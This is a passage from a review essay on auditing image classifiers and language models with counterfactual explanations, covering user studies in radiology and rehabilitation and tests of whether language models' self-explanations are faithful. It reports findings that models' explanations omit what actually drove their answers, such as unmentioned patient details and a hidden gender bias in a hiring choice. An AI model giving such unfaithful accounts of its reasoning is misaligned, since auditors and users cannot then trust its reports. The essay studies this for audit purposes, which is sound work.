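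Compared with the heatmaps, the counterfactuals raised confidence by 0.15 points for true positives (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points for false positives (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower scores for false positives and write that the results raise concerns about overconfidence, though some of the dataset's labels may have been wrong. The gap between true and false positives widened by only 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18 even if all the answers were independent, so the study does not establish that counterfactuals helped the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones.

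*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), an extended abstract about the same experiment, reports that for masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 for true positives and fell by 0.03 for false positives. These are the two best results out of six, so chance may explain part of them. But the result for masses has a plausible explanation. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port.

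One radiologist also became convinced that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, just because the X-ray showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. An audit needs findings like this, and it fits with another of the study's results, that the regions highlighted by every method hardly overlapped with those that experts had marked as pneumothorax. But Cohen and colleagues had not planted the shortcut and report no test in which they removed the tubes, so we can't tell whether the radiologist was right.

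The videos may have hidden some of the classifier's errors. The software chose the size of the shift, λ, so that the classifier's output fell by 30%, which may not be enough to reverse the label. When the patient had the condition, redrawing the X-ray with the autoencoder lowered the output by 0.12 on average even with no shift, so the autoencoder had lost something that the classifier used, and the radiologists could not have seen that feature change.

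### Therapists and laypeople given wrong advice

In *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, Lee and Chew (2023) studied what people do when an AI model gives them wrong advice. The participants were seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no experience in it. They watched videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth and scored the quality of the movement, first alone and then with the model's score. In one condition, a chart showed the three features that had most influenced the model's score. In the other, participants also read how the features would have to change for the model to give a different score. In each condition, the model scored three videos correctly and five incorrectly.

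The table shows the effect of adding counterfactuals, with Lee and Chew's counts divided by the number of wrong or right scores each group saw.

| Group | Increase in wrong scores rejected | Increase in right scores rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31 percentage points) | 6 of 21 (29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |

By these counts, the laypeople became much better at telling wrong scores from right ones, but the therapists mostly became more sceptical of all the scores, right or wrong. The therapists still made five more correct decisions out of 56, because most of the model's scores in the experiment were wrong. In practice, the model would be right far more often. If it were right 80% of the time and the therapists reacted the same way, then in every 100 cases they would reject about 6 more wrong scores but also about 23 more right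 ones.

The laypeople's improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Lee and Chew measured how far participants' performance fell below their unaided assessments after they saw a wrong score. The laypeople's F1-score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer accepted errors out of 50, unless the laypeople were already doing better in the counterfactual condition before they saw the model's scores. The therapists' F1-score fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, so wrong advice harmed both groups' performance with either explanation.

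*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests the effect of showing users counter-explanations, which are not counterfactuals, only when their trust is high. This reduced over-reliance without increasing total inappropriate reliance. The paper reports both over-reliance and under-reliance, which makes it easier to see whether people became more discerning or just more sceptical.

### Predicting what the model will do

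Another way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict a model's output. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) did this with 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each participant predicted whether a classifier would label each of 12 chest X-rays as pneumonia. The classifier was wrong on half of them. One group could use a slider to turn each X-ray into its counterfactual. The other two groups saw heatmaps from standard methods, LRP for one group and LIME for the other.

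The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers much more accurately than the other groups, by 1.47 standard deviations over the LRP group and 1.55 over the LIME group. But a counterfactual can reveal the classifier's answer. If the lungs become clearer as the participant moves the slider, the classifier must have labelled the original as pneumonia. Participants can work that out without knowing how the classifier would label the next patient's image.

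Mertes and colleagues also asked participants which image features the classifier used. The counterfactual group more often gave the right answer, the cloudiness of the lungs. This is better evidence of understanding, but cloudiness is also a valid sign of pneumonia, so the study does not show whether participants would have noticed a classifier relying on a shortcut. The counterfactual group trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, despite its errors. Participants had little chance to notice those errors because the feedback after each case showed the classifier's prediction, not the actual diagnosis.

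A newer experiment took the explanations away before asking for predictions. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw no explanation, a second saw how important each feature was, a third saw ordinary counterfactuals, and a fourth saw *interval counterfactuals*, which give a range of values for each feature instead of a single value.

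When participants could see the model's price and the explanation, the interval group estimated the true price better than the group with no explanation. The group with ordinary counterfactuals did not do significantly better (p = 0.079). When participants later had to predict the model's price without seeing an explanation, the groups did not differ significantly. The explanations did not measurably help participants predict the model's behaviour on other houses, which an auditor would need to do.

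The interval group also chose to use the model's estimate more often than the group with no explanation, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People generally made larger errors on their own, so relying on this model was probably wise. The experiment cannot show whether they would have stopped relying on a faulty one. The differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues claim that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the others.

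Recent research on medical images has tested the images but not whether they help people catch a model's errors. In the *RoentMod* study, radiologists judged whether edited X-rays looked realistic and showed the intended finding, but the evidence that classifiers used shortcuts came from the classifiers' outputs. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) checks its results with six additional models, which all rank the competing methods in the same order. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist would notice a model's errors.

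### Finding a reason for whatever the explanation shows

Rationalisation, the habit of finding a sensible reason for whatever an explanation shows, can make a shortcut look like sound medical reasoning.

Singla and colleagues (2023, *Medical Image Analysis*) observed something similar in 12 radiology residents. The residents looked at six chest X-rays that a classifier had assessed for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. For each X-ray, they first saw only the classifier's decision, then a heatmap and two videos in random order. One video showed a counterfactual made with the researchers' method, and the other was made with CycleGAN, an image generator that converts images from one class to another.

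The residents rated how well they understood the classifier's decision on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.72 with the researchers' counterfactuals and 3.14 with no explanation. This was the only statistically significant difference, and it is probably less certain than the test implies, because the test treated all 72 ratings in each condition as independent although they came from 12 people.

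The residents' comments are more informative for an auditor. In 23 responses given without an explanation, residents either said that the decision made sense because it was correct or assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did. One resident assumed it compared the width of the heart with that of the chest. Mertes and colleagues had the same problem in a pilot study with ten people, so in the main study they asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking what the classifier would predict.

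If a radiologist believes that a classifier measures the heart, a counterfactual with a larger heart will seem to confirm it, and the radiologist may disregard other changes in the image, such as brightness. In 17 responses, residents did mention density, brightness or other attributes unrelated to cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned shortcuts. However, the CycleGAN videos prompted the same number of these comments even though they often failed to reverse the classifier's decision, so the generators may have caused the changes instead.

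Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The news site DHInsights reports an experiment in which laypeople used an AI model's diagnoses. When the model was wrong, their accuracy dropped by 14.6% if they saw only its answer, and by 21.1% if they also read an explanation written by a language model. Counterfactual images may not have the same effect, but the risk is obvious when a generator adds convincing signs of disease that the audited model did not use.

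An auditor can measure rationalisation by showing experts some counterfactuals made for a different classifier along with the real ones. If the experts accept both kinds equally readily as explanations of the audited model, their acceptance is weak evidence that they understand the model.

### Mistaking a model's dependence for a cause

Someone who correctly identifies which factors a model uses may still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with laypeople in the UK and Ireland. Participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary, considering nine factors that included his education, whether he had an office plant and whether he rented a penthouse.

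The first experiment split 93 people into three groups. One group considered the factors without hearing about any AI model. Another learned that a model used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the model would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor, on scales from 0 to 100: whether people with, say, an office plant tend to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one to raise his salary. Compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals did not significantly change the answers to the first question (p = 0.36), but they led to stronger recommendations (p < 0.001). This suggests that the counterfactuals made participants more willing to act as if the factors caused higher salaries.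 The exceptions were education and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to raise a salary. The overall effect was small.

The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but gave half of the participants a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note said that the model had learned correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations rather than what causes a higher salary. The note weakened their recommendations (p = 0.01), which then did not differ significantly in strength from those of people who saw only the prediction.

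An audit report could include a similar note beside each finding, for instance that paler eyelid margins raise a classifier's score for high blood sugar but may have nothing to do with what causes high blood sugar. Tešić and Hahn did not test experts, and a dermatologist who knows what causes melanoma may be harder to mislead about pigment than a layperson is about office plants. But experts have no such knowledge about an unexplained feature, and Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on unfamiliar subjects.

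### Ratings by people and by language models

People can prefer the explanation that leads them to make more mistakes. Lee and Chew's participants rated the system without counterfactuals as more useful and less frustrating, and said it took less effort. They gave it an average trust score of 73.78 out of 100, compared with 45.20 for the system with counterfactuals. The model was right in only 37.5% of the cases, so the lower score was closer to the model's actual accuracy. Decisions took an average of 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 seconds without them.

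Röber and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that people consistently call counterfactuals useful or satisfying, but that performance improved in only some of the studies. They also criticise trust questionnaires as unreliable and easy to misinterpret, so they measured how often people chose to use the model.

People's ratings may favour the wrong counterfactuals for an audit. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings from about 200 people and finds that feasibility and trust best predict overall satisfaction, but an audit may need infeasible changes, such as a different race. Automatic measures may also differ from people's preferences. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025)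 found that the counterfactual people preferred matched the one chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases.

Human ratings are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried using language models as a substitute. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses language models to predict how people would rate counterfactuals. It also mentions a separate project that repeated an earlier user study with seven language models instead of people and reproduced some of the study's conclusions. This is some evidence that language models can imitate people's opinions of an explanation, but not that they can find the faults an expert would find. Imitating an average rating could also hide differences between people, since the 2025 analysis of satisfaction found that ratings depended on the rater's background.

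Language models' predictions need to be checked as carefully as people's. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted a model's answers to altered questions, with and without a written explanation. On one set of questions, the explanations raised the share it predicted correctly from 40% to 57%. But they also led it to attempt 85% of the questions instead of 66%, and it was no more accurate on those it attempted (59% with explanations, 60% without).

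Newer language models might do better, but the evidence so far does not justify using them in place of expert raters in an audit. An auditor could test a language model by giving it and a group of experts the same mix of faulty and sound classifiers, then comparing their hits, their false alarms and the features they name.

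## Auditing language models with counterfactual texts

Because language models work with text, some parts of an audit are easier than they are with images. An auditor can change one word of a patient's message without training a generator, find every difference between the two versions with a word-by-word comparison, and test the edit with only query access. But a language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, which may be convincing and wrong.

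An auditor can ask the model what change to the input would have altered its answer, or edit the input and measure how its answer changes. Either way, the evidence comes from running the edited text through the model.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Suppose a language model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high risk for heart disease. A clinician asks what would have made the rating low, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have. This reply is a *self-generated counterfactual*. To test it, the auditor opens a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains nothing from the first, and enters the same patient with a blood pressure of 110. If the model now rates the risk as low, the counterfactual is valid. The auditor then tries values between 110 and 135. If the rating is already low at 130, the counterfactual was valid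 but a poor guide to the model's threshold.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this kind of test on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could ask each model about every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They therefore knew the nearest input that would change each answer, and could calculate how far a suggested counterfactual overshot it:

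excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x\*)

Here x is the reference case, x′ is the model's suggestion and x\* is the nearest input that gets the other answer. The distance d divides the change in each feature by that feature's range, then averages over the features. In the income task, age runs from 17 to 96 and education has 24 levels. Suppose being eight years older is enough to change the answer, which is a distance of (8/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.05. If the model suggests 16 more years and seven more levels of education, the distance is (16/79 + 7/23)/2 ≈ 0.25, so the excess is 0.20.

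When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones that changed the input far too much. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where o3 had to raise a house's price above the threshold, it returned the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. An auditor learns almost nothing about which feature matters from such an answer.

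When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the edits were often too small to change the model's prediction. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the share of counterfactuals that were the nearest possible rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the models' failures. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the main cause. Difficulty with the distance formula can't explain o3's failures either, because o3 always identified the nearest of four candidates in a separate test.

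They also read 30 of the reasoning traces a DeepSeek model generated before answering. In these traces, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often referred to another model's decision boundary. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), methods for making self-explanations more faithful remain limited.

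### Why the test needs a fresh context

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the earlier conversation affects the test. They gave seven open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) a target answer and asked them to edit the input to produce that answer. They checked each edit in a fresh context and again in the original conversation. The table shows how often two of the models gave the target answer.

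| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, fresh context | Llama, same conversation | Mistral Small 24B, fresh context | Mistral, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Income over $50,000 | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| School mathematics problems | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |
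| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

On the mathematics problems, none of Mistral's edits worked in a fresh context, but 86% appeared to work in the original conversation, where the target answer was visible. For Llama, the earlier text lowered the share of edits that appeared to work on four of the six tasks. Because the earlier text can raise or lower this share, an auditor can't test in the same conversation and correct for the difference afterwards.

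A model may also produce an invalid counterfactual because it lacks skill at the task. In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer changed from 16 pounds to 25. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the revised problem. It made arithmetic mistakes both times, so the example is weak evidence of whether it could predict its own behaviour.

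In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, and also found that larger models did better. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

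The rate at which a model's edits to a text change its own answer measures the validity of those edits, though some papers call it faithfulness. Anyone can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without knowing anything about the model that will classify it. As a control, an auditor could have a different model write the edits. If those edits are just as short and change the audited model's answer just as often, the audited model's own edits are not evidence of self-knowledge.

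Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. One prompt told the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this prompt raised the overlap with the marked words on film reviews from 43% to 60% but lowered validity from 92% to 82%, so an edit can look more sensible to a reader and still be worse evidence about the model. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, the prompt raised validity in 11 and lowered it in 9.

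That study appeared in September 2026 but used models from 2024, and the newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested date from 2025. Comparable results do not seem to exist for models released in 2026, and those models may do better. An auditor who wants to use a current model's counterfactuals should run the test on that model.

### Testing proposed edits on industrial messages

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested self-generated edits outside medicine. They had GPT-4o label messages sent between industrial devices as normal or critical, with "critical" including cyberattacks. A program converted each message into a short string of tokens giving its direction, its length, the time since the previous message, any error, and a function code for the requested operation.

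GPT-4o received the string and the label in a second call. It copied the tokens that supported the label and proposed one replacement that should reverse it, such as changing function code 129 to 3. When the researchers ran the edited string through the same classifier, the label changed in 23.4% of cases. It changed in 73.2% when they instead deleted all the tokens GPT-4o had cited.

The cited tokens therefore often affected the label. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because deleting several tokens is a bigger change than replacing one. Deletion also produces strings unlike any real message. The prompt told GPT-4o to treat malformed function codes as critical, which might explain some of the 44% of normal labels that changed after deletion. The prompt also described which signs were suspicious, so GPT-4o may have cited those signs because of its instructions.

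The 23.4% is also ambiguous because some messages may have no single replacement that reverses the label. Each field has a limited set of values, so an auditor could test all such single replacements to distinguish messages for which GPT-4o missed a successful edit from those for which none existed.

### Editing a triage message

When auditors write the edits, they can test features that the model would never mention. Suppose a hospital plans to use a language model to sort messages from patients, and asks it whether the writer of this message should be seen today:

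> I'm 45 and I've had a headache since this morning. It came on gradually. I have no fever and my neck isn't stiff.

Clinicians first list the details that should affect the answer, such as how quickly the pain began, and those that should not, such as spelling and tone. Someone then makes one edit at a time, and the auditor collects 50 answers to each version. The counts in the table are invented.

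| Edit | Should the answer change? | Answers of "seen today" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 of 50 |
| "came on gradually" becomes "reached its worst within a minute" | Yes, because a sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain | 47 of 50 |
| "headache" becomes "headahce" | No | 12 of 50 |
| "It came on gradually" becomes "I think it maybe came on gradually" | Unclear, because the edit changes both the tone and a clinical fact | 24 of 50 |

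The last edit was meant to make the patient sound less sure, but it also made it less certain that the pain began gradually, which could make a careful doctor more cautious. Because the patient's tone and the clinical information are entangled, an auditor might mistake reasonable caution for different treatment of anxious patients. A word-by-word comparison would show the added "I think" and "maybe", but it takes clinical knowledge to see why they matter in that sentence. The auditor could instead put the hesitation somewhere harmless, for example by starting the message with "I suppose I should introduce myself".

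### Why one answer is not enough

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same message can get different answers. In the example, the model recommends an appointment for the original message 20% of the time. If the auditor asks once before a harmless edit and once after it, the edit will seem to have changed the decision 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers each time would only reduce this to about 19%.

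With 50 answers to each version, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The 4-point difference for the misspelling could easily be due to chance, but the 28-point difference for the hesitant version is unlikely to be. Detecting a 10-point difference would take more than 120 answers per version. If the auditor tests many edits, some will exceed the margin of error by chance, so edits that seem to have an effect need to be retested with a second set of answers.

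Most models have a setting, called *temperature*, that controls how random the answers are. Setting it to zero makes the answers nearly repeatable but hides how close the decision was, because an answer with a 51% chance would look the same as one with a 99% chance. The repeated answer may also depend on the exact wording of the question, so an auditor who uses a temperature of zero should vary the wording, as Mayne and colleagues did.

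### Comparing measured effects with the model's explanation

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used edits of this kind to check whether models' explanations name what influenced their answers. A second language model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in each question, such as a patient's age or vital signs, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version. They defined the effect of a concept C as

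effect(C) = average over edits of D_KL[answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original]

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. In the triage example, the effect is about 1.30 for the sudden onset, 0.20 for the hesitant tone and 0.005 for the misspelling. The divergence is never negative, so random variation always looks like a small effect. To reduce this problem, Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

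They then measured how often the explanations cited each concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's citation rate and its effect, taken over the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the citation rate rises in exact proportion to the effect, and negative if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the least effect.

A high score can hide an important omission. Suppose 90% of the explanations in the triage example cite the speed of onset and none cite tone or spelling. The correlation would be 0.99, even though the hesitant tone more than doubled the number of appointments. An auditor should therefore look at each concept as well as the score, as Matton and colleagues also recommend.

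On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% credible intervals overlap almost entirely, so the order of the models is uncertain. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused meals. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question affected Claude's answers most (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, though removing those had an effect of only 0.07.

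Explanations can hide social bias in the same way. Given a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman applying for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

For the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because they found it hard to judge what a changed clinical value would imply. Their example is a rise from 30 to 35 in a measure of how well the heart pumps, whose significance a cardiologist could assess. Removing a concept can also mislead, because a doctor may assume that a patient's mental state was normal if the text doesn't mention it. The method also fails in some cases where concepts are correlated. If an edit removes a patient's age but leaves the fact that she has retired, the model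 can still infer roughly how old she is. GPT-4o, one of the three models examined, also sometimes made errors in the edits.

### Changing clinical messages without changing the medicine

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested nine edits that should not affect treatment, including swapped gender, typing errors, extra spaces and more colourful language. Four language models read patient messages and answered whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or other resource. The average shift rate for advice about managing at home was 6.4% with extra spaces and 12.9% with colourful language.

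The result for extra spaces is easier to interpret because a simple program inserted them, and they can't change the symptoms a message describes. A language model wrote the colourful versions, and its versions of the messages about cancer were roughly 15% longer on average, so changes other than the colourful language may account for part of the 12.9%.

Gourabathina and colleagues used clinicians' annotations as the correct answers, which let them distinguish errors from changes in advice. After a gender swap, for instance, the rate of errors that reduced a patient's care rose by about 5 percentage points on the question about managing at home. This comparison works only if the edit does not change the clinical details, because an annotation made for the original message may be wrong for a message with different symptoms.

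*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also includes human answers to the edited texts. Thirty-six medical students answered the same three questions about 800 original and edited vignettes, with three students per vignette. Their answers are a useful control, because if people with medical training also change their decisions after an edit, the edit may have altered something clinically relevant.

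The study concludes that gender and style edits affected the language models more than the students, but its measure does not establish this. The researchers used *mutual information*, which measures how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the edited version. It can't be high when one answer is very rare, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it in 2% of cases and gives the same decision on every edited version would score about 0.10. Students who recommend it in 40% of cases and change 20% of their decisions would score about 0.18, and so seem more consistent. A better test would count the changed decisions and compare them with the changes between repeated answers to the same text.

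The control was more informative when GPT-4 turned each vignette into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then summarised the patient's replies. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often for the summaries than for the originals, while the models' average recommendations changed little. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have hidden or omitted relevant facts. If so, the advice should have changed, and the models' consistency is not reassuring. But different students read the two versions of each case, so some of the changed decisions on individual cases could be due to disagreement between students.

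### What expert review of the edits adds

A clinician who compares an edited message with its original can catch faults that a word count or a second language model may miss. The clinician should review the edits before anyone sees the audited model's answers, so that the results don't influence which edits seem fair. For each pair, the clinician can list every clinical fact that differs and say whether the right advice has changed. Auditors can rewrite an edit that fails the review, as with the hesitant headache message, or keep it as a test of two changes together.

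The medical students in the MedPerturb study could not point out what an edit had altered, because the researchers made sure that no student saw two versions of the same case. That was a sensible way to collect independent decisions. In the studies of self-generated counterfactuals, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used only automatic measures and suggest human surveys as future work. Kong and colleagues also leave evaluation by industrial security experts to later research, so it is unknown whether an engineer would consider their single-token edits realistic.

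Cost is one obstacle. The students took about five minutes per vignette and earned $60 an hour, so three readings of 800 vignettes took about 200 hours and cost $12,000. Specialists would charge more. An auditor with a smaller budget could use simple programs to edit spacing and spelling, since those edits need little review, and save the clinicians' time for edits that change symptoms, tone or the patient's circumstances.
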